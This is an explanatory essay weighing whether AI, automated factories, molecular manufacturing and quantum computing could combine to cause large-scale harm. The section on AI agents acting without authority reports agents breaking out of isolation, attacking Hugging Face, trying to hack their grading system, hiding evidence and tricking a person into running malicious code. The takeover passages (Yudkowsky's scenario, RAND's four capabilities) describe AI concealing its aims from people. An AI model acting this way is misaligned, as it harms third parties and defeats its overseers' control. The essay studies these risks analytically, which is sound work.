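| Recovering from faults | Remote restarts and adjustments | Robots that can repair a wide range of other machines |
| Avoiding refusal or notice | Privately owned printers and machine tools | Equally private equipment that can make new materials in quantity |

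## Factories that build factories, and molecular manufacturing

Automated factories might one day build more factories without human workers. The largest harms in the combined scenario, apart from those that spread by themselves, such as an epidemic, would require production on a huge scale, and therefore something like these factories. Molecular manufacturing is a more ambitious proposal to build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly where they are wanted. Nobody has built either kind of system, so the evidence consists mostly of calculations.

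### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar named the idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect AI to automate office work before physical work, because office tasks are less varied, take place entirely on computers, and are much better documented in data. They also expect physical growth to be slower than progress in AI, partly because a company can run millions of copies of a program at once but would need years to build millions of robots. The industrial explosion would then unfold in three stages.

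In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them and give advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive, better organisation would triple the output of firms, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round to about ten times today's physical output.

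The estimates of the first two gains come from studies comparing the best workers and firms with average ones. These gains may overlap, since well-run firms tend to hire good workers. The third gain is doubtful for the world as a whole because manual workers already far outnumber office workers, as a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out. A tenfold increase therefore looks optimistic, although another commenter thought the studies might miss a few exceptionally productive workers.

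In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would probably reproduce as a whole, by making the parts for the machines that make the parts, rather than any single robot copying itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it, the number of robots could double about once a year.

One of their calculations compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturers produced 2.6 trillion dollars of value in 2022 with 5.4 trillion dollars of buildings and equipment (the note prints "bn", evidently a slip). If they had made nothing but buildings and equipment, they would have needed

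5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce as much as they already had. Davidson and Hadshar think that excellent AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that working day and night would outweigh the costs they left out. The result is roughly a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US labourer earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and twice as productively would earn 240,000, so if it cost 100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates less than six months, and adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow even faster. However, using today's price assumes that the robot factory already exists. Allowing for new factories raises Davidson and Hadshar's estimate to between one and two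 years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. Their appendix ends by expecting "a few years", which is not entirely consistent with these estimates.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. The doubling time falls to days or weeks, an estimate based mainly on biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar check whether industry could reach this speed before it ran out of energy. They calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as companies had made by 2025. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production. If robot costs halved with every three doublings, the middle of that range, a billionfold increase would make robots a thousand times cheaper and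 cut the doubling time from a year to about nine hours.

The most favourable value gives a doubling time of about a thirtieth of a second. No factory could double that fast, so the method must fail somewhere before that value, and it is hard to know how far to trust its less extreme results. The comparison with animals also has problems. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* noted that animals eat food that other organisms have already made, and estimated that industry uses about 100 times as much energy per kilogram because it starts from rock. A co-author replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles within days. But duckweed gets its ingredients from air and water and does not have to smelt metal.

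If the doubling time *T* stays constant, the number of robots after *t* years is

N(*t*) = N(0) × 2^(*t*/*T*).

The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently. At that rate, there would be about 3.2 times as many after ten years. If the number doubled every two years, there would be 32 times as many, and if it doubled every year, 1,024 times as many. Starting from 100,000 humanoid robots, doubling every year would produce about 100 million, or one for every 80 people. Small changes in the doubling time therefore greatly change the result, and the estimates are not accurate enough to distinguish one year from two.

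### Binder's estimate from industry data

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed calculation of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists but that there is no further new technology. By AGI he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to this.

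Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. For an economy that reinvests everything, they lead to the equation

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Here *x* is the output of each industry, *A* is what the industries use up per dollar of output, *D* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and *K* is the equipment and buildings they need for each dollar of annual output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible growth rate *g* and the mix of industries that achieves it.

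For example, an imaginary economy with a single industry might spend 50 cents of every dollar it produces on materials and energy and 10 cents on replacing worn-out machines, which leaves 40 cents for new ones. If it needs 80 cents' worth of machines to produce a dollar a year, it can grow at a rate of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5 a year. Growing continuously at that rate, it doubles in (ln 2) / 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

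Binder applied the method to about 400 US industries and found a doubling time of roughly a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his longer technical series, shows how it changes as he adds more realistic assumptions one after another:

| Assumption added | Doubling time with today's operating hours (years) | Doubling time with round-the-clock staffing (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
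| Robots and computers have to replace the workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to arrive | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of the robots makes little difference. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Most of the effort in the growing economy goes into construction, metals and machinery.

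Growth would be slower at first, because machinery is only about 1 per cent of present US output, compared with 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change, using energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If new equipment takes half a year to arrive and people reinvest half of all output, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Over the same 6.6 years, a steady yearly doubling would have multiplied it by nearly 100 instead of four. The economy could not grow a thousandfold in a decade, although the number of robots could, because there are so few of them now.

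The calculation assumes that AI can already do all the necessary work. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems right. Binder writes that the usual economic forecast of slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that this could be correct.

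### Energy, mines and missing parts

Energy is the clearest physical limit. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* observed that a solar panel needs between one and four years to collect as much energy as it took to make, and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. The limit is slightly looser, because new panels start contributing energy before they have recovered what it took to make them. Panels that recover that energy in one year could double in about eight months if all their output went into making more panels. But the panels would also have to power the rest of the factory, and batteries or other storage would take additional energy to make. Other commenters replied that better technology, perhaps nuclear fusion, could shorten the time needed to recover the energy.

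Binder's own figures confirm that energy matters. He expects an economy four times today's size to have nearly exhausted the world's oil. An economy run entirely on electricity would double in about 1.4 years with nuclear power, or 1.5 years with solar panels and batteries. Even these times assume round-the-clock staffing and leave out delays and consumption. The table above is therefore somewhat optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. The solar figure also assumes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed in a later comment was not enough.

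Metals look less restrictive. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost has a small effect. Copper is the hardest case that Binder examines in an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Copper ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent now. An economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15 per cent, and would need roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment for each tonne of copper. Aluminium, which is plentiful, could replace copper in most electrical uses.

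The time needed to open a mine may be a bigger problem than the cost. A critic of Davidson and Hadshar says companies usually spend more than a decade on exploration and feasibility studies, then over four years on permits, planning and construction. One of the two replied that a three-year construction time would not limit industry to one doubling every three years. If robots doubled every year, they could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the last. This works if the builders know where the ore is and start early enough to meet expected demand, but it does not help with unexplored deposits.

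Factories also take time to build, and Binder's calculation allows for this. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. In his model with round-the-clock staffing, delays of up to two years for buildings would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.5 years. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he gives each industry its own delay and gets almost the same result.

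Computer chips are a more serious gap. A commenter on Binder's first instalment thought advanced chip production could plausibly be the main obstacle to yearly doubling, because it is very complex and has long lead times. The commenter did not expect it to prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could expand their production early to allow for delays. He also admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry in his data. It could easily be, because an input-output table records how many dollars of electronics an industry buys, but not that a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

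Economists call this kind of obstacle a weak link. If a product takes ten steps of equal length and machines make nine of them instantaneous, production becomes only ten times faster. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary study of US growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that weak links restrain explosive growth even though machines improve much faster than workers. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that AI will transform science and technology but that growth will still be far slower than theorists of explosive growth expect.

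Binder answers that workers replaced by machines can move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before workers ran short, and by then AI would probably have automated the rest. But this works only if former drivers and accountants can learn the remaining tasks, which may require the rarest skills.

The remaining tasks may also be far more than one in 20. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents an illustrative model which assumes that physical tasks need much more computing power than cognitive ones. In the model, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, but those dates depend entirely on the assumed numbers. Binder expects a much shorter gap, because an AI that can do every remote job could also control a robot. He points out that people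 have done skilled work with remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so the hardware is good enough when something intelligent controls it. This is a fair point about dexterity, but today's automated factories still depend on people for much else, including setup and repairs.

AI might also learn more from each experiment than people do. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one commenter compared modern engineers, who can design a working rope bridge on the first try, with ancient builders, who failed many times before succeeding. The author who replied expected a superintelligent AI to learn perhaps ten times as much from each robot it built. He thought this would bring one large gain, after which costs would fall at the usual rate, though he later conceded that the improvement might last longer.

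### Drexler's proposal

Molecular manufacturing would avoid some of these limits by making factories very small. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, outlined the idea in a 1981 paper and made it famous in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists look for conditions that favour the collisions they want. Drexler proposed using a tiny arm to bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece, let it bond there, and return for another. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed machines made of stiff, diamond-like carbon that would work in a vacuum. Many small devices would pass their products to larger ones until the result was big enough to hold.

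Tiny mechanical arms can work quickly because they have little distance to cover. *Engines of Creation* described a hypothetical "assembler" of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second, and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Fifty doublings at that speed would take 14 hours and produce about 10¹⁵ assemblers, if they had enough energy and materials. Drexler warned that such machines might get out of control and consume living things, a possibility that became known as "grey goo".

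Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked the proposal in *Scientific American* in 2001. He calculated that one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make some 30 grams of a product, so the plan could only work if assemblers copied themselves. He thought they could not, for two reasons. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. About a dozen atoms influence one another in a chemical reaction, and an assembler would need an arm to control each of them, but the arms would also be made of atoms and would not all fit. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, that an atom would often stick to the arm instead of coming off in the right place.

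Drexler and several colleagues replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. They cited the ribosome, a molecular machine that makes proteins in living cells by positioning reactive molecules without fingers. Stickiness need not prevent assembly either, because a molecule will leave the tool if it bonds more strongly to the workpiece.

The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes need water, and that machines that worked in water could not make steel, silicon chips or most other important industrial materials. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water, because they would guide reactions by mechanical positioning. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the desired way,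 and accused Drexler of frightening children.

Smalley's objections are stronger against a universal assembler that can build anything than against a machine that uses a few well-chosen reactions to build one kind of material, which is closer to what *Nanosystems* described. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build things precisely, but not that dry, diamond-like ones can. In *Soft Machines* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones argued that biology succeeds at this scale because its flexible parts exploit constant random motion, which rigid machinery would have to resist.

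In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that molecular manufacturing might eventually reach, and it recommended experiments. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found little agreement on whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive. Open Philanthropy said that the technology, if it worked, could let people design new weapons and produce them quickly and cheaply with a very small manufacturing base.

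### Experiments on single atoms and molecules

Experimenters have done some of what Smalley doubted, a few atoms at a time. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. In 2012 a group in Australia positioned one phosphorus atom in silicon precisely enough to make a working transistor. Such work is far too slow for manufacturing. It also requires a very clean vacuum and usually extreme cold, and the microscope is vastly larger than anything it builds.

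Chemists have made more progress with molecules that work in liquids. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported an artificial molecular machine that moved along a track and joined amino acids in a set order. About 10¹⁸ copies working at once produced a few milligrams of product. Other researchers have built movable arms from folded DNA. Drexler suggested designing new proteins as a first step toward molecular manufacturing in 1981, and AI has made this much easier. These devices resemble biological machinery more than the machines described in *Nanosystems*, and none can copy itself from simple ingredients.

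In more than four decades, researchers have shown that some individual steps are possible, but not that a machine could carry out billions of steps reliably or build another machine like itself. Slow progress under modest funding gives no reason to expect the goal to be reached soon, though it does not prove that the goal is impossible.

### Nanotechnology in arguments about AI takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, often uses molecular machines to explain how a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity without an army of robots. *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes an AI that persuades people to make the first components without telling them the purpose. Those components build more capable machines, and the AI soon no longer needs human help. Yudkowsky uses the scenario to illustrate what such an AI could do at a minimum, not to predict what it would do.

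In a 2023 essay, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the technology behind this story, "diamondoid bacteria", which is Yudkowsky's name for tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. Titotal found that few researchers had ever worked on building diamond structures in this way, and that they had made little progress in the laboratory. Titotal also argued that accurate quantum calculations quickly become impractical as a system grows, so an AI could not design the machines by thought and simulation alone and would have to run a long series of experiments.

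Yudkowsky's supporters can correctly answer that the past output of a few human researchers is weak evidence of what a superintelligent AI could do, but that leaves open how long the AI would need. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, almost nobody tries to estimate how long an AI of a given ability would take to develop a particular physical technology. Until someone does, titotal's essay is better evidence about the current state of the technology than about what a much more capable AI could eventually achieve.

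The main disagreement is therefore about how many experiments an AI would need. With only a few, it might develop molecular machines before anyone understood what it was doing, whereas thousands would require equipment, materials and time, giving people more chances to notice.

### What better simulation could settle

A large quantum computer seems to address titotal's point about calculations, because it could find the energy barriers for a single step more accurately. This would help determine whether a molecule would bond where the designer wanted. A clear negative result for the essential reactions would also be useful, because it could rule out a particular design.

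However, quantum computers have no obvious advantage on this problem. Diamond-like carbon, like most molecules, usually has one dominant arrangement of electrons, so approximate methods on ordinary computers work well. In 2008, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle studied 65 reaction sequences for building diamond structures. They calculated 1,321 reaction energies on ordinary computers and included 354 unwanted side reactions. Some steps are harder to calculate because they break bonds and leave electrons unpaired, but they involve few atoms. Molecular manufacturing, which could make the combined scenario's factories most powerful, may therefore be the technology in it that least needs a quantum computer.

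Accurate energies would also not answer the hardest engineering questions. If one atom placement in a million went wrong, a machine of a billion atoms would contain about 1,000 mistakes, and one of them might jam it. A simulation can estimate how often a known side reaction will occur, but it will not include a stray molecule that nobody expected. Friction, wear and heat depend on the whole machine, which is much too large for an exact quantum calculation.

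Somebody has to build the first machine with existing tools, which are far less precise, and no calculation can replace that step. Simulation could reduce the number of failed attempts, perhaps greatly, but the only convincing test of a self-copying machine is to build one and see whether its copies also work.

### From industrial capacity to harm

Robots that double their number every year could do good or harm, depending on what they make and who controls them. They could build houses and hospitals, and Binder thinks that within a decade or so of full automation they could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American.

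Arms production is the most direct danger. If two countries' industries double every year and one starts two years earlier, it will have four times the other's capacity. The leading country would need few workers to make weapons and, as the weapons became more autonomous, fewer soldiers to use them. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill list as a question for discussion whether a leading country could outgrow all the others combined and dominate them. Fear of that outcome could push several countries to expand as fast as possible.

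Rivalry might even be necessary for the fastest growth. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy so many goods if production kept doubling. Another replied that an arms race has no natural limit, unlike the demand for cars. People currently reinvest only about 20 per cent of what they produce, and a co-author of *The Industrial Explosion* said that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. The explosion would therefore be fastest in scenarios where governments or companies have the strongest reasons to put growth ahead of consumption.

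Concentrated power is a danger within countries too. Binder argues that governments have had to pay some attention to their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler with automated factories and weapons would need citizens much less, which Binder compares to the position of states that live on oil revenue. This would not require a disobedient AI or a secret laboratory.

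Molecular manufacturing would make both problems worse by shrinking the factory. Inspectors can see a steelworks in satellite images, but they might not find a weapons plant that fits on a desk. Drexler came to regard deliberate misuse as a bigger concern than grey goo, the uncontrolled spread of self-copying machines. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories fixed in one place would be more efficient than machines that roamed and copied themselves, so there was no industrial reason to build such machines.

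Loss of human control is the danger closest to the second form of the combined scenario. An AI system that depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines would endanger itself by killing those people. Once robots could do all this work, that restraint would disappear, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner. Large automated industries would take years to build, and they would be built openly, with help from governments and investors who wanted their products. An AI system would not have to build them in secret if people were willing to build them and put it in charge.

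## Whether the combination adds danger beyond simpler routes

Putting an AI system in charge of factories would be especially dangerous if it acted outside its authority, as several AI agents did in 2026. Those incidents are the best evidence so far on the first premise, which concerns a capable AI system put to harmful use. They have little bearing on the fifth premise, that deployment moves faster than defences, or on whether anyone able to satisfy all five premises would need such a complicated plan.

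### AI agents acting without authority

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. According to METR (2026), a research group that investigated the incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

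IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and reached a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this. Fortune (2026) reported early on that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and OpenAI said they had no malicious intent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later said they had also tried to break into the system grading them.

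Hugging Face took three days to notice the agents and many hours to remove them, and its staff then rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, noticed unusual activity on its own systems only on 19 July, three days after that announcement, and acknowledged its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

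The agents tried thousands of methods at once, repeated work they had already finished and produced long stretches of disconnected text. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they also tried to hide or erase evidence, though Hugging Face found that they did this badly. Persistence can make up for poor judgement on a computer network, where a failed attempt uses almost no resources. In a laboratory, every failed attempt uses materials and time, and an agent that kept repeating finished work would waste both.

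Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all from tests in which its models had internet access by mistake. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information. Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for the fictional target of its test, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and Mythos 5 released harmful software that real systems installed.

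The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are counts rather than rates, so they don't show which model misbehaves more often. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one action was an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. This matters to the combined scenario because an AI system without robots would have to deceive or pay people to do its physical work. Researchers working with an Alibaba model had already noticed unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency in December 2025. In principle, an agent could spend such earnings on laboratory services.

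Estimates of how often agents misbehave vary widely. California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Many of the incidents under investigation may be much less serious than a loss of control, and the number of reports can rise simply because people have started looking for incidents.

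None of these incidents is known to have involved a quantum computer. The published accounts describe ordinary software and servers, and mistakes in how people set up tests. The most obvious use for a quantum computer in a break-in would be to defeat encryption, but the machines of 2026 are far too small for that. The incidents did not involve laboratories or factories either. Stuart Russell calls them "significant loss of control events" and says they have so far occurred in cyberspace.

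The first premise requires both an AI system that can complete a long research project and a way past the safeguards. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can get past some safeguards, even when nobody wants them to. They are weaker evidence that agents can complete long research projects, since a few days of hacking is very different from months of developing a physical product. They also don't show that any agent had a lasting hostile goal. Most of the agents were pursuing tasks people had set, and ignored or misunderstood the limits of those tasks.

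In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warning concerns software alone. It also made people quick to suspect AI when things went wrong. After a series of technical failures in November, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. Investigators linked one failure to a router installation, and the companies attributed two others to a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

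### Making something and deploying it

Even if an AI system produced something dangerous, someone would still have to move it, keep it in working order and expose many people to it before anyone stopped them. A substance that works in a sealed container may degrade in sunlight or disperse until it has no effect, and a test on a realistic scale could reveal the project.

The difficulty of causing large-scale harm depends on whether the harm spreads by itself. If it doesn't, doubling the number of victims takes roughly twice as much of the product and more deliveries that someone might notice. An epidemic needs far less production because each case can cause others. Cases can double repeatedly, like the robots in an industrial explosion, but much faster. If they doubled every five days, for example, there would be 64 times as many after 30 days and 1,024 times as many after 50, so responding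 on day 30 instead of day 50 would leave one-sixteenth as many cases to deal with. This growth lasts only while most people remain susceptible and nobody changes their behaviour, and in practice people start avoiding one another when they hear of a deadly disease.

Defenders could also use AI, quantum simulation and automated laboratories, perhaps to identify a threat, find a treatment and produce it. They may benefit from automation sooner than an attacker, because a laboratory that still needs ten technicians is very useful to a vaccine manufacturer that can hire them openly, but of little use to someone who must work in secret. Defenders can also share their results, order materials without disguising the purpose and ask governments for help.

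In other ways the attacker has the advantage. An attack needs to succeed only once, whereas a new medicine has to be safe and may have to reach billions of people. AI might shorten the search for a treatment from years to days, but trials, production and distribution could still take months. In a fast-spreading epidemic, those months could matter more than the time AI saved.

Computer security offers a small example of defence adapting to a new threat. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, US banks restricted what their own agents could access and how long they could run, and prepared backups in case they had to shut one down. No bank had suffered a similar incident. Reuters also reports that AI tools help people find software flaws faster. This can help banks repair flaws, but it can also help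 intruders exploit any the banks have missed. The banks had a warning from somebody else's accident, though, and the first physical catastrophe might come without one.

### Multiplying the premises

Each added requirement lowers the probability of the combined scenario or leaves it unchanged, which is one of the main reasons for calling it far-fetched. People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, because the detail makes it easier to imagine. For a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and another group to estimate the probability of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first group's question also covered floods caused by a California earthquake. A scenario that includes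 a quantum computer and an automated factory may be persuasive for the same reason.

Very capable AI could make all five premises more likely by helping engineers build quantum computers, run factories and solve the remaining design problems. The premises would then tend to be true together, and multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly understate the danger.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody develops very capable AI. If they do, each of the five premises is 90 per cent likely; if they don't, each is 10 per cent likely. Suppose also that, once it is known whether very capable AI exists, the premises no longer affect one another. The probability that all five are true is then

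0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.118,

or about 11.8 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, in which very capable AI exists.

Someone who looked at each premise separately would give it a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. Treating the five as independent would then give

0.26⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12 per cent, which is about a hundred times too low. The mistake is to keep using 26 per cent after learning that some of the premises are true. In this example, if the first premise is true, the second becomes 65 per cent likely, because the truth of the first is evidence that very capable AI exists. If the first two are true, the third is 86 per cent likely.

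The common cause is therefore a good answer to anyone who simply multiplies five small numbers. But it works only if capable AI makes every premise more likely, and that is doubtful for two of them. Better AI could make the second less likely by improving classical methods, and its effect on the fifth is unclear because it would help defenders too. If very capable AI raised the other three premises to 90 per cent but left these two at 10 per cent, the joint probability would be

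0.2 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0015.

This is 0.15 per cent, close to the figure obtained by wrongly assuming independence. The result depends far more on the effect of capable AI on the two doubtful premises than on the general connection between the technologies.

### Dropping the quantum computer

The combined scenario is one way in which AI and automated manufacturing might cause large-scale harm. A broader scenario drops the second premise and allows the design to come from any source, including an ordinary computer, an AI model or a long series of experiments. Every case of the combined scenario is also a case of the broader one, so

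P(harm with a necessary quantum result) ≤ P(harm with any sufficient result).

In the first version of the example, removing the second premise raises the probability only from 11.8 to 13.1 per cent, because that version assumes a 90 per cent chance of a necessary quantum result whenever AI is very capable. Present evidence on quantum chemistry suggests a much lower chance. If it were 5 per cent with very capable AI and 1 per cent without, the combined scenario would have a probability of about 0.66 per cent, while the broader one would stay at 13.1 per cent. About 95 per cent of the danger would then come from cases that did not need a quantum computer.

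A quantum computer could also contribute something without being strictly necessary. The counterfactual contribution of a technology is what it adds to a danger beyond what would be possible without it:

contribution = P(harm if the technology is available) − P(harm if it is not).

Suppose a group would succeed in 120 of 1,000 attempts without a quantum computer and in 125 with one. If the group used one in every attempt, all 125 disasters would involve a quantum computer, but it would have added only five. Evidence that a group used a quantum computer would therefore not be enough to show that the attempt would have failed without one.

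The best argument for a larger contribution is probably secrecy. If simulation replaced 100 experiments at a rented laboratory, the laboratory's staff would have 100 fewer chances to become suspicious. But AI models can also replace some experiments, and they can run on ordinary computers that the user owns. The first quantum computers large enough for useful chemistry will probably be scarce and closely supervised, so renting one might attract more attention than it avoided.

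Automated manufacturing could contribute more, because it replaces accomplices who might refuse or go to the police. Suppose each accomplice has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the project. The chance that nobody reports it is then about 8 per cent with 50 accomplices (0.95⁵⁰) and about 60 per cent with ten. These results depend on the assumed numbers, and a disciplined state or a group of committed extremists might keep a secret much better. Automation would still help a project with few willing helpers, whether or not the design came from a quantum computer.

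### Easier routes

Anyone able to meet all five premises would probably have a simpler way to cause the same harm. A government with a large quantum computer and automated factories would also have armed forces, and perhaps nuclear weapons. A small group would struggle to obtain either the computer or the factories. An AI system that could take over both might do enormous damage through computer networks alone. California's lawsuit mentions possible attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions, none of which would require a new molecule.

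Martin ranks eight kinds of weapons technology that advanced AI could improve. He considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the near-term dangers because AI can help with them largely through software, they can do great damage, and the barriers to obtaining them are falling. He puts autonomous drones and faster weapons research in the intermediate group, and weapons that use nanotechnology among the long-term risks. He says he scored the likelihood and severity of his scenarios by intuition, so the ranking is only a rough guide to which dangers come first. Still, it suggests that a specialist in AI misuse can describe a wide range of catastrophes without giving a quantum computer an important role.

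Defences could close some of the easier routes, and an attacker might then look for an unfamiliar design that defenders hadn't prepared for. This is the strongest reason to monitor new design methods, but it isn't specific to quantum computers. AI models and automated experiments already work, and they can also produce unexpected designs.

### RAND's study of human extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines some of the simpler routes. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by assuming that an AI had the goal of killing everyone and working out whether it could succeed by exploiting nuclear war, pathogens or climate change.

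This is a very demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. It concluded that even launching all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave some people alive, because there are too many people spread too widely. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles.

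The team could not rule out the other routes. It considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It also found that certain industrial greenhouse gases, much more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The amount needed is less than the mass of plastic produced worldwide in a year, but to make that much, an AI would still have to direct a huge industry while evading international monitoring.

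Vermeer and his colleagues identified four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help and conceal its actions for long enough.
4. It would have to keep working after the society that supported it had collapsed.

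They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. Those capabilities do not include quantum computing. Automated manufacturing would help with the second and fourth, and reduce the need for the third. Industry can already produce the gases in bulk, so that route would not need a new design.

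RAND's result is less reassuring about catastrophes short of extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI could cause considerable devastation if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would count as a failure to cause extinction in Vermeer's analysis, but it would meet the definition of the combined scenario. The study also examined only familiar threats, so it doesn't rule out a superintelligent AI inventing a new one.

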